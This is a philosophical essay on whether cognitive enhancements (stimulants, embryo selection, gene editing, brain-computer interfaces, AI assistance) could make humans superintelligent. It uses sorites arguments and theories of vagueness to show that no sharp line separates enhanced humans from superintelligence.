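*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes the best-known case for counting some tools as part of the mind. It begins with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to rotate a shape 90 degrees in their heads, but only about 0.3 seconds to rotate it on the screen, including the time to choose the button. They often rotate shapes on the screen just to find out whether they will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would accept that the implant's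 work is part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no difference between the implant and the button except that the implant is inside her head, and they argue that location alone cannot determine whether the rotation counts as thinking.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have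 gone there instead, although nothing inside his head would have been different.

Four features make the notebook a good case. Otto consults it whenever it is relevant, can get at the information easily, accepts what he reads without question, and wrote each entry because he had consciously accepted it at the time. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether belief requires the fourth feature. They also allow that intermediate cases, such as a diary that its owner sometimes forgets to check, may have no definite answer. In 1998, they thought the internet would lack several of these features for most people.

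In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind of a *coupling-constitution fallacy*, the mistake of inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are closely connected. The nerves that control a muscle are closely connected to it, but they are not part of it. To show that a notebook is part of someone's mind, they argue, one needs an account of what makes a process mental. They propose that thinking involves representations whose meaning does not come from convention. The words in Otto's notebook mean what they do only because English speakers use them that way, whereas in their view a thought about a tree needs no such agreement.

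Adams and Aizawa concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive, so their alternative is also unfinished. The comparison with muscles also leaves out part of Clark and Chalmers's case, which depends on what the notebook does as well as how closely Otto is connected to it. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind against both criticisms. But Adams and Aizawa are right that notebooks and memories work very differently. For example, people tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and a notebook has no such pattern. Whether Otto's notebook does "the same job" as Inga's memory therefore depends on how detailed the description of that job is.

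If Clark and Chalmers are right, some tools may count as enhancements. On Gertler's reading of their argument, a calculator that someone keeps clipped on and uses consistently may be part of her cognitive system, which would in a sense make her better at arithmetic. Erler and Müller acknowledge this challenge to their distinction between enhancements and tools, but point out that it depends on a controversial thesis.

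An AI assistant is a harder case than a notebook. Someone who consulted one about everything and accepted each answer without hesitation would meet the first three conditions but fail the fourth, since most of the answers would be new to her. Oddly, the third condition also means that the less carefully she checks the answers, the stronger the case for counting the assistant's intelligence as hers. If she checks them all, she is treating the assistant as an adviser, as she would a clever colleague.

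### Posthuman capacities and radical enhancement

An enhancement in Erler and Müller's sense may take a person only slightly past what is normal. Two other definitions are meant to describe beings much further past it. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defines a *posthuman* as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, which is a general capacity that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human could attain without new technology. The three general capacities he lists are staying healthy and active, thinking, and enjoying life and responding to it with appropriate emotion.

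This test is demanding because it compares a capacity with the *maximum attainable*. The student who learned to repeat about 80 digits did so through practice alone. An implant that gave everyone the same span would clearly be an enhancement, since the normal span is about seven, but it would not give them a posthuman capacity, because a human has already reached 80 without it. A span of 80 for digits only would also be too narrow to count as a general capacity.

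In another respect, the test for being posthuman is easier to meet than the one for superintelligence, because a single posthuman capacity is enough. A woman in perfect health at 170 with an ordinary mind would be posthuman but not superintelligent. Bostrom describes how a person might change gradually. At first she concentrates better, recalls names when she needs them and notices connections she used to miss, but all her abilities are still within the human range. By her 170th birthday, she and her friends use a language descended from English to discuss thoughts that unaugmented people could not have. She becomes posthuman somewhere between these stages, but Bostrom does not say where.

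The philosopher Nicholas Agar draws a similar line and warns people not to cross it. According to a review of his book *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he calls an enhancement *moderate* if it brings an ability to a level within or close to what is currently possible for human beings, and *radical* if the result will "greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings". He classifies enhancements by their results, whatever the method, so an implant, an edited gene or a new kind of schooling could all be radical. His examples of radical enhancement include living for a thousand years and running a marathon in fifteen minutes, which would require an average speed of about 170 kilometres an hour. He accepts that the boundary is somewhat vague but thinks he can still reject the clear cases of radical enhancement.

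Agar accepts that radical enhancement would be useful, since people with vastly better minds would presumably cure more diseases, but he thinks they would lose things that are valuable in themselves. For example, a chess player with a brain chip that gave her Deep Blue's ability to evaluate 200 million positions a second could play Deep Blue on equal terms, but she would miss the experience of developing her talent over many years. The reviewer is not persuaded and suggests that people that clever would find problems hard enough to interest them.

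The reviewer also objects that computers have already raised human intellectual abilities far beyond anything possible in the eighteenth century, so a philosopher of that time could have used Agar's definition to condemn computers as radical enhancement. This objection assumes that a computer enhances the person who uses it. If it is only a tool, people today have roughly the same abilities as people then but much better equipment, and nobody's mind has yet been radically enhanced.

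### Stimulants in healthy adults

Drugs are the most thoroughly tested method. Most of the research is on three prescription stimulants: methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine, prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil, prescribed for excessive sleepiness. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined placebo-controlled experiments in which healthy people who were not short of sleep took a dose of one of these drugs. On average, methylphenidate improved performance by about 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by about 0.12, while amphetamine had no reliable benefit. A gain of 0.21 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. It would equal about 3 points on an IQ scale, although the experiments tested particular abilities such as memory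 and attention, not IQ.

Other reviews have reached similar results. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) covers 19 placebo-controlled trials in people who had slept normally, and also estimates an effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation. In *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, Ilieva, Hook and Farah analysed 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine with a total of 1,409 participants. They found somewhat larger effects on memory after a delay, but also signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published.

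Some earlier estimates were much higher. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites an older meta-analysis that found an effect of 1.4 standard deviations for methylphenidate. According to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, the same analysis found some effect on memory but no significant improvement in attention or executive function (the ability to plan and control one's own thinking). A large effect on one kind of test is not the same as an increase in general intelligence. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil work no better than computer training, exercise or sleep, although the public regards drugs as a fundamentally different kind of enhancement.

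Most of these experiments use short laboratory tests, which may be a poor guide to performance on long and difficult work. Chess is closer to such work. *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (Sebastian, Gränsmark and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial with 39 male players. Each player received all three drugs and a placebo at different times, and neither the players nor the researchers knew which one he had taken on a given day. Under each treatment, he played twenty 15-minute games against a computer program adjusted to his strength.

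All three drugs made the players think for longer. Learning & the Brain's account of the trial for teachers, *This is Your Chess on Ritalin*, gives averages of 9 minutes 13 seconds per game on the drugs and 7 minutes 17 seconds on the placebo, so players on the drugs lost significantly more games by running out of time. Across all 3,059 games, none of the drugs improved their results.

Modafinil and methylphenidate did improve scores when the researchers left out the 183 games that players had lost on time. Chess Daily News' *Even Chess Leagues Have to Deal With Performance-Enhancing Drugs* puts the gains at 15 and 13 per cent. These figures need caution because the drugs affected which games were left out. Players who run out of time have often been in a difficult position, so leaving out those games may have removed more defeats from the drug groups than from the placebo group. The analysis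 of all the games avoids this problem, and it found no improvement.

According to the researchers, quoted in Chess Daily News, the drugs make players more able or willing to spend time on a decision but do not improve the quality of thinking "per time unit". This would bring a person closer to V(h), the best she could do within ordinary human limits, without loosening those limits. It would also help only when she has time to spare. In a 15-minute game she doesn't, so extra thought on one move leaves less time for the others.

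A later trial found something similar in a task without an opponent. MDedge's *Cognition-boosting 'smart drugs' not so smart for healthy people* (2022) describes how 40 healthy adults solved complex problems after taking methylphenidate, dexamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo. On the drugs they tried harder, spending more time and making more moves on each problem, but their overall performance was no better.

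### Choosing among embryos

Genetic methods could produce larger gains, but there is much less evidence for them. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos, and a laboratory can calculate a *polygenic score* for each one. The score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers have estimated these effects by comparing the DNA of very large numbers of people. Parents could then pick the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence.

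The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

gain = i(n) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the predictions among one couple's embryos, in IQ points, and i(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n embryos is above average. For 10 embryos i(n) is about 1.54, and for 100 it is only about 2.51, so having many more embryos helps surprisingly little. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom used σ = 7.5 in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), which leads to these predictions:

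| Number of embryos | Predicted gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 |

The figure of 7.5 is optimistic because it assumes a score that captures all of the relevant genetic effects, and real scores capture only a small part of them. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance is 225. If half of that variance comes from genetic effects that simply add together, and half of that genetic variance lies among the children of one couple, the variance among embryos is about 56 and the standard deviation is 7.5. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues used the scores available at the time and predicted an average gain of about 2.5 points, with wide uncertainty for any one child. They also found that in large families with adult children, the child with the highest score for height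 was usually not the tallest.

Predictors have improved since then, and companies have begun to sell this kind of screening. The Guardian reported in 2024 that one of them, Heliospect Genomics, was advertising gains of more than six IQ points. That figure is a prediction from the scores, and testing it would mean waiting for the children to grow up and comparing them with siblings from embryos not selected for intelligence.

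Shulman and Bostrom also discuss a more speculative procedure, in which scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the cells of selected embryos, combine them to make new embryos, and select again, repeating this over several generations in a laboratory. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos each time might raise IQ by as much as 65 points after five rounds and 130 after ten. The procedure requires safe human eggs and sperm made from stem cells, which nobody had produced when the two wrote. It also requires genetic scores that still predict well among people unlike any in the original data.

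Embryo selection also fits awkwardly with Erler and Müller's definition, which refers to improving *someone's* functioning. Selection determines which of several possible children is born, and that child has the genes she would have had anyway. A gain of 2.5 or even 12 points would also usually leave her within the normal range. Selection could still change what a population can do, especially at the top, where a small shift in the average greatly increases the number of people above a high cutoff.

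### Proposals for gene editing

Editing could improve a particular embryo and give it variants that neither parent carries. The physicist Stephen Hsu supposed in *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (2014) that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence, each by a very small amount. If each is like a coin toss, an average person has about 5,000 of the favourable versions, with a standard deviation of 50. Somebody with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average, which Hsu translates into an IQ of more than 1,000.

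The arithmetic is correct, but the result holds only if the effects keep adding up far outside the observed range. An IQ of 1,000 also has no clear meaning, because the scale measures how a person ranks among other people. Smaller changes would depend less on these assumptions. In Hsu's model each favourable variant adds about 0.3 points, so 50 successful edits would add 15 points. Researchers would first have to find out which variants cause the differences, because many of those in a polygenic score only lie near the causal ones in the genome. They would also have to check what else each edit affected.

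Gene editing in humans is still a long way from this, and nobody has used it to make a person more intelligent. Doctors have treated inherited diseases such as sickle cell anaemia by editing a single place in the genome of a patient's cells. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court sent him to prison for it. If the resistance had worked as he intended, it would have been a therapeutic enhancement, like a vaccine.

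*Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), an essay by the pseudonymous writers GeneSmith and kman, proposes changing a large number of gene variants in the brain cells of living adults. The editing machinery would have to reach most of those cells safely. Many of the variants may also have their effect while the brain is developing, in which case changing them in an adult would do little.

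### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and uses software to turn it into commands. Some BCIs record it from outside the skull, for example through electrodes in a headband. Others use electrodes inside the head, which give clearer signals but require surgery. Erler and Müller list the risks as scarring, bleeding, infection and brain damage.

The most impressive results come from brain implants in people with paralysis. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first patient could move a cursor and click on targets at up to 8 bits a second. That is a little above the 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second reported for people using a mouse. However, the tests were different, and the company's figure is one man's best performance. Other implants turn attempted speech into text. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reached 62 words a minute with a woman who could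 no longer speak intelligibly, but about a quarter of the words were wrong when she could use a large vocabulary. Nicholas Card and colleagues reported in 2024 that a man with a similar condition could hold conversations at about 32 words a minute, with over 97 per cent of the words correct.

At 1 bit per character, as in the calculation for typing, these speeds come to about 5 and 3 bits a second. This is an enormous improvement for the patients, but much slower than ordinary conversation, which runs at around 150 words a minute. Erler and Müller would call these devices therapeutic enhancements, since they restore a normal ability through an abnormal one, the control of a machine by thought. But no BCI has been shown to let a healthy person communicate faster than she could with her hands and voice.

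Better electrodes may not change this very much. If Zheng and Meister are right that people can only decide what to do at about 10 bits a second, then the fingers are not the main obstacle, and an implant that bypasses them would gain little speed. To gain more, it would have to reach some faster stream of thought, if there is one.

Sending information into the brain might do more, but that research is at an earlier stage. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. They recorded the activity patterns that preceded successful recall, then stimulated the same region with those patterns. The patients' scores on memory tests improved by roughly a third. This is direct evidence that stimulation can help memory, but the study was small and many of the patients already had impaired memories,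 so it doesn't show that the method would help a healthy person.

Companies promote consumer devices more openly as enhancement. BrainCo designed a headband to measure students' attention from outside the skull, and says its data can support games that train concentration. Some Chinese schools have tried it. Erler and Müller note that other researchers question both this claim and how accurately such headsets measure brain activity, and that students might concentrate harder because they know somebody is watching. Musk's larger ambition is for implants to produce superhuman intelligence by merging people with AI, but Erler and Müller observe that it is much less clear how this would happen.

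### People working with AI

Working with an AI system requires no surgery, and the measured effects on performance are much larger than those of drugs. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations. That is about three times the effect of methylphenidate in Roberts and colleagues' analysis, although the tasks were different.

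They also compared each combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, and found that the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. People sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. In another experiment, on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Both results fit the general pattern, in which combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. Combinations also did relatively better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions, but few of the experiments involved creative work.

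These experiments mostly used systems that are now very old by the standards of the field, but a trial with a more capable one had a similar result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult case histories and let half of them use the language model GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could easily be chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who used the model gained almost nothing from it, perhaps because they did not know when to believe its answers.

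*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, tested how students performed after losing access to AI. Nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with or without GPT-4, then took an exam without it. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than those without GPT-4, but 17 per cent worse in the exam. Another group used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away the answer. They did 127 per cent better in practice and about as well in the exam as the students who had practised without GPT-4.

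Experienced professionals may lose skills too. In another 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22 per cent of patients, compared with 28 per cent before its introduction. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so the drop may reflect other changes over the same months, such as in the doctors' workload or the kind of patient they saw. But a decline is what Erler and Müller's discussion of mental atrophy would lead one to expect.

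All of these studies tested systems well below the best of October 2026. As AI improves, it will outperform people at more and more tasks. If the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found still holds, adding a person will then reduce performance more often than raise it, unless people get better at knowing when to defer to the AI.

### Whether the gain belongs to the person

Taking a technology away and measuring what ability remains is too strict a test of whether it enhanced someone's intelligence. The Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot fail this test, because they ended up worse off. But a stimulant would fail too, since its effects disappear when the drug wears off, and most people would still say that the person who took it did the thinking herself. For a permanent implant, the result would depend only on whether a surgeon was willing to remove it.

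It seems more useful to ask whether the person or the adviser does the thinking. Erler and Müller describe Theodore, who wants to save for retirement but doesn't want to learn about investing. He leaves the decisions to a financial adviser, human or artificial, and spends his time on other things. This is sensible, and his savings may do well, but he hasn't become a better investor. Erler and Müller are less comfortable with someone who hands over her serious moral decisions and can only repeat the reasons the machine gave her. They prefer an adviser that questions her like Socrates until she reaches a better view by herself, or one whose reasons she considers before deciding whether to follow its advice. With either adviser, at least some of the improvement would be in her own thinking.

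If a person and an AI system together achieve no more than the system would alone, the person contributes nothing to the result, and it would be strange to call her superintelligent because of it. Clark and Chalmers could reply that the system is part of her, as Otto's notebook is part of him. But Otto wrote his notebook, and it contains what he has learned. Someone who reads out answers she could neither have produced nor checked has a much weaker claim to them.

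Chess players already treat these cases differently. A player who secretly copies a program's moves during a tournament is cheating, and nobody thinks her wins make her a stronger player. A grandmaster who studies the same program at home, as the four did with AlphaZero, can still use what he learned when he plays without it.

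## Why no sharp line separates enhanced humans from superintelligence

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero improved their minds, but not by enough for anyone to call them superintelligent. If technology kept improving a person a little at a time, she might eventually count as superintelligent, but nobody could identify the day she first did. "Superintelligence" is vague because it has clear cases, clear non-cases, and borderline cases, with no evident cut-off.

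A word can be vague in two ways. "Bald" has *degree vagueness*, because the amount of hair on a head varies along a continuum and no single hair marks the point where baldness begins. "Religion" has *combinatorial vagueness*. The philosopher William Alston pointed out that it has several criteria, such as prayer, ritual, a moral code and belief in gods. *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, a paper on kinds of vagueness, reports his view that an activity that meets all the criteria is a religion and one that meets none is not. If an activity meets a middling number, the word neither applies nor fails to apply.

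"Superintelligence" is vague in two ways. First, "greatly" in Bostrom's definition is a matter of degree. Second, "intelligent" leaves open which qualities matter and how to combine them into a single measure. The encyclopedia article *Vagueness* (Égré, 2026) uses the word as an example of this problem.

### A thousand times faster in 695 steps

Suppose the brain of a woman of ordinary intelligence is copied into software, and this *whole-brain emulation* at first runs at the speed of her own brain. An operator then repeatedly raises the speed by 1 per cent and changes nothing else. After n steps, the emulated woman thinks 1.01ⁿ times as fast as an ordinary person.

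| Steps | Speed, compared with a person | Time she needs for a year's thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | a year |
| 70 | 2 | six months |
| 232 | 10 | about five weeks |
| 463 | 100 | under four days |
| 695 | just over 1,000 | under nine hours |

Now consider this argument:

1. At step 0, she is not a superintelligence.
2. For every step n, if she is not a superintelligence at step n, she is not one at step n + 1.
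3. Therefore, she is not a superintelligence at step 695.

The first premise seems obvious, because at step 0 she is an ordinary person on different hardware. The second seems hard to deny, because one more step only lets her finish eight hours' work about five minutes sooner, which can hardly turn a person into a superintelligence. But at step 695 she can do the thinking of a 40-year career in about 80 hours, which fits Bostrom's description of a speed superintelligence. The conclusion therefore looks false, even though the premises look true and the reasoning looks valid.

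Philosophers call this a sorites argument, after the Greek word for a heap, because the original version asked how many grains make one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), such an argument needs a series of cases ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies. Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must clearly apply at one end and clearly not at the other. The argument also works backwards. If the operator starts at 1,000 times human speed and slows the emulation one step at a time, the same reasoning implies that an ordinary woman is a superintelligence.

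Someone who agrees with Chalmers that speed is separate from intelligence can accept the conclusion about step 695, since on his view the woman never became more intelligent. But this reply works only for an example in which speed alone changes. The operator could instead improve her memory, methods and speed together, a little at a time, until she outperformed everyone at everything. Some of these steps would be larger than 1 per cent. Working memory, for instance, holds a whole number of chunks, so the smallest increase from four is to five. But it is no more plausible that a fifth chunk would turn a person into a superintelligence than that five minutes would.

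The logician George Boolos found a reason to reject premises like the second without finding the faulty step. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains, such a premise implies many sensible statements about neighbouring cases but also, when applied repeatedly, some ridiculous ones. Here it implies that if she is not a superintelligence at human speed, she is not one at a thousand times human speed, which few people who believe in speed superintelligence would accept. So the premise must be rejected, but in ordinary logic, denying it means that a single step turns her into a superintelligence, which looks just as unbelievable.

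### Three theories of what goes wrong

*Epistemicists* accept that there is such a step. They think that vague words have sharp boundaries and that vagueness is only ignorance of where those boundaries are. Suppose the woman first becomes superintelligent at step 412, where she thinks about 60 times as fast as a person. The second premise is then false, because it fails between steps 411 and 412. But nobody could know this. Someone who called her a superintelligence at step 412 would be right only by luck, because they would have been just as confident at step 411, where they would have been wrong.

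Epistemicism keeps ordinary logic intact, but one has to believe in the hidden boundary. The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks that usage fixes a word's boundary, although nobody knows all the facts about usage or the rule that links them to a boundary. The rule may also be unknowable, since the obvious test of a proposed rule is whether it gives the right boundary, which nobody knows. Epistemicism is particularly hard to accept for "superintelligence", because it is hard to see how so little usage could pick out step 412 over step 411. People have applied "bald" to real heads for centuries, but nobody has ever met an emulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people leave criteria undeveloped where they have had no need to decide.

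*Supervaluationists* think the meaning of "superintelligence" is unsettled and can be made precise in many acceptable ways. For example, it could mean a mind at least 10, 50, or 500 times as fast as a person. A statement is true if it comes out true on every acceptable version, and false if it comes out false on every one. "She is a superintelligence at step 695" is therefore true. "She is a superintelligence at step 300", where she thinks about 20 times as fast as a person, comes out true on some versions and false on others, so it is neither true nor false.

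Every version draws a line somewhere, so the second premise is false on every version, which for supervaluationists makes it false. But the versions draw the line in different places, so there is no particular step at which the premise fails. Supervaluationists therefore have to accept that "there is a step at which she becomes a superintelligence" is true, although it is not true of any particular step that she becomes a superintelligence there. Critics find this nearly as odd as a hidden boundary. Supervaluationists reply that a sharp boundary would require a particular step, and on their theory there is none.

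*Degree theorists* allow a statement to be partly true, rather than only true or false. They might give "she is not a superintelligence" a truth value of 1 at step 0, 0 at step 695, and something in between at the steps between them. If the value falls evenly, it drops by 1/695, or about 0.0014, at each step. In a standard version of this logic, an if-then statement whose second part is less true than its first falls short of 1 by the difference. Each of the 695 statements of the form "if she is not a superintelligence at this step, she is not one at the next" is then about 0.9986 true. People accept these statements because they are so nearly true, but the 695 small losses add up to 1, enough to take the argument from a completely true premise to a completely false conclusion.

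Degree theorists disagree about what is wrong with the argument. Some say that a premise must be completely true to be acceptable, so the second premise fails. Others, following Kenton Machina, say that a valid argument's conclusion cannot be less true than its least true premise. By that standard, the premises are acceptable but the argument is invalid.

It is hard to say what the numbers mean and where they come from. Égré describes a 1907 proposal by the mathematician Émile Borel, who used the variation in where speakers draw the line. If 30 per cent of people would call the woman a superintelligence at step 300, one could assign the value 0.3. This gives the numbers a source, but they measure agreement among speakers, and one would need a further argument that agreement is the same thing as truth.

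These theories disagree about logic and meaning, but none of them would help an engineer decide when to announce the first superintelligence. Epistemicists think she could never find the boundary, and the other theorists think there isn't one.

Defining a grey zone between enhanced humans and superintelligence replaces one sharp line with two, and neither is any easier to justify. Suppose a mind up to 10 times as fast as a person is not a superintelligence, one at least 500 times as fast is, and anything between is borderline. If 10 times is clearly not enough, 10.1 times is unlikely to be a borderline case. The grey zone has no exact start, just as there is no exact moment when day turns into twilight. Philosophers call this *higher-order vagueness*. It is also a problem for supervaluationists, who have to say which precise versions of a term are acceptable, and for degree theorists, who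 have to say where truth first falls below 1.

Diana Raffman, another philosopher, suggests that when people are led through a sorites series one case at a time and eventually switch their verdict, they also become inclined to reclassify several of the cases they have just judged. An observer watching the emulation speed up might deny that it was a superintelligence at steps 280 to 299, say at step 300 that it was, and then feel that it had been one for some time. The observer would never give two neighbouring steps different verdicts at the same moment. Critics object that this explains how people judge but not what is true. It is still a plausible prediction about people, and it suggests that observers of gradual enhancement would notice the change only after it had happened.

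### Seven parts of the comparison

Only speed changes in the emulation example, but judging a real person or machine requires settling several other questions. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Defining superintelligence involves at least seven such choices, each with its own borderline cases.

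Even when people can measure a margin exactly, they can disagree about whether it is large enough to count as greatly exceeding someone. Chess ratings convert the gap between two players into an expected score. A player rated 10 points above the world champion would score about 51 points in 100 games against him, and hardly anyone would say she greatly exceeds him. With a lead of 400 points she would score about 91, which clearly is enough. With a lead of 200 she would score about 76, and people could reasonably disagree. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of AI, uses two terms for this reason. *Superhuman* AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals, but might be only mildly so, while *superintelligent* AI is so far ahead that people cannot compete with it in any practically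 important domain. A system could also fall on the border between the two.

The breadth requirement is vague because "virtually all" doesn't specify how many exceptions are allowed. Suppose an enhanced woman is far ahead of everyone in 95 fields out of 100 and ordinary in the other five. Most people would overlook the five if they were things like judging wine and composing limericks, but she might fail at most of what she attempted if they were persuasion, long-term planning, judging character, learning from mistakes and knowing when she is wrong. Counting exceptions is therefore not enough, because some matter more than others.

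Reliability matters less when people can check the results. Suppose a mind can prove a theorem that no mathematician has been able to prove, but only in 1 attempt out of 100. If the attempts are independent, 300 of them give about a 95 per cent chance of at least one correct proof, and a proof checker can pick it out from the failures. For practical purposes, the mind is then superhuman at proving this theorem. If it diagnosed a mysterious disease with the same success rate and nobody could check the diagnoses, they would be useless to a doctor. Most work falls between these extremes, because people can check some of it, slowly and imperfectly.

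Whether the emulation outperforms an ordinary person can depend on the time allowed. Suppose a problem takes the person 100 hours of thought, and the emulation runs 30 times as fast. With a deadline of four hours, the emulation gets 120 hours of thinking and solves the problem, while the person gets four and doesn't. With a deadline of a month, both solve it. The emulation far surpasses people at urgent work but only equals them at work that can wait, so any judgment of its ability depends on the deadlines of the tasks it is tested on. A problem that would take a person 10,000 years also counts as urgent, because the person's lifespan limits the time available.

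Specifying which humans to compare against removes only some of the vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about height with the example "tall for an eighteenth-century French man", which still has borderline cases. The choice of humans can also determine whether a mind counts as superintelligent. For example, a mind that matched the best specialist in every field would know far more than any individual human ever has, since nobody is an expert in more than a few fields, but it would not surpass the best specialist in any field. Genewein and colleagues think that a system with roughly this profile, at expert level across a broad range of tasks and no higher, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between what they call AGI and ASI.

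Where the line falls also depends on whether we compare the mind with an individual or a group. An enhanced woman might outperform any individual scientist and match a laboratory of 30, but fall well behind a whole research field. Genewein and colleagues avoid the choice by setting their threshold above large, well-coordinated groups. This threshold is clear in principle but hard to apply, because real groups are rarely well coordinated, and we would have to estimate how much better a perfectly coordinated one would do.

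It is also unclear when a group of enhanced humans would count as a single mind. If 1,000 people had implants that let them exchange thoughts at the speed of speech, they would still be 1,000 separate people. If the implants worked as quickly and fully as the connections within a single brain, the group might be one mind. Increasing the bandwidth by 1 per cent at a time from the first case to the second produces another sorites series.

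How far an enhanced person surpasses others also depends on the tools available. Someone who remembers every page she has read would greatly outperform ordinary people in a closed-book exam. If the others could use a search engine, her lead would be much smaller, although she would still be quicker and would notice connections between things she had read years apart. There is no neutral way to decide which test is fair, particularly if Clark and Chalmers are right that a reliable tool can be part of its user's mind.

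### A baseline that people can raise

The choice of permitted tools also depends on the date. A clerk with a pocket calculator could outperform a roomful of clerks from 1900 at arithmetic, but she has no advantage today because everybody has one. Genewein and colleagues fix their human baseline at 2010 for this reason.

If the baseline moves, a person could stop being a superintelligence without any change in her mind. Suppose a woman receives an implant in 2050 that puts her far above everyone else in virtually every field, and by 2080 everyone has the same implant. She was a superintelligence in 2050 and is an average human in 2080, although she can still do everything she could before. If we fix the baseline at 2050, she is still a superintelligence in 2080, but so is everyone else, and the word no longer describes anyone unusual. Either baseline is reasonable. Employers would presumably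 prefer the moving one, while historians might prefer the fixed one because it lets them say that human abilities grew enormously.

Genewein and colleagues mention an extreme case in which people match a superintelligence by first building one. If this counted as matching it, no machine that people are able to build could ever surpass them. It would credit people with everything in what Bostrom calls their indirect reach, which is as absurd as calling someone strong because they own a crane.

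To block this, Genewein and colleagues limit both the technology and the time that the human side may use. Neither limit would be enough alone. A group that started with 2010 technology and had a century might build a superintelligence along the way, and a group with only ten years could do it quickly if it started with later technology. How much time is too much depends on how difficult superintelligence is to build, which nobody knows.

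They also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, which avoids choosing a date. It defines an ASI as a system that performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. Some systems already pass this test on single tasks. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, for example, adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better than the person at the task. To count as an ASI, however, a system would have to pass the test on virtually every task, even if the group were organised as well as possible.

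Genewein and colleagues reject this definition. They think it might set a much higher bar than their own, because people may be able to use AI to increase their abilities even when the AI is already a superintelligence. They also worry that it would mislead readers, since people would still have to direct an ASI towards results they found worthwhile, even if they had no thinking to contribute. "Virtually" is also as vague here as it is in Bostrom's definition. The system presumably still counts if the group improves the result by 0.1 per cent, but not if the group improves it by 20 per cent.

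### Ranking a fast mind against a clever one

Even if people agreed on exact measures for every part of the comparison, they would still have to decide how to combine them. Suppose mind A thinks 100 times as fast as an ordinary human, with the same quality of thought, while mind B thinks only twice as fast but with five times the quality. A resembles an emulation running at high speed, and B resembles a person with a greatly enhanced brain. Which one is more intelligent overall depends on how much weight speed gets relative to quality.

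One way to answer is to take logarithms, so that each doubling counts equally, and give speed a weight w between 0 and 1:

index = w × log(speed) + (1 − w) × log(quality)

An ordinary human has a speed and a quality of 1, and so an index of 0. A and B come out equal when

w × log(100) = w × log(2) + (1 − w) × log(5)

which gives w = log(5)/log(250), or about 0.29. A ranks higher if speed has more weight than that, and B ranks higher if it has less. The table converts the index back into a multiple of the ordinary human level.

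| Weight on speed | A | B | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
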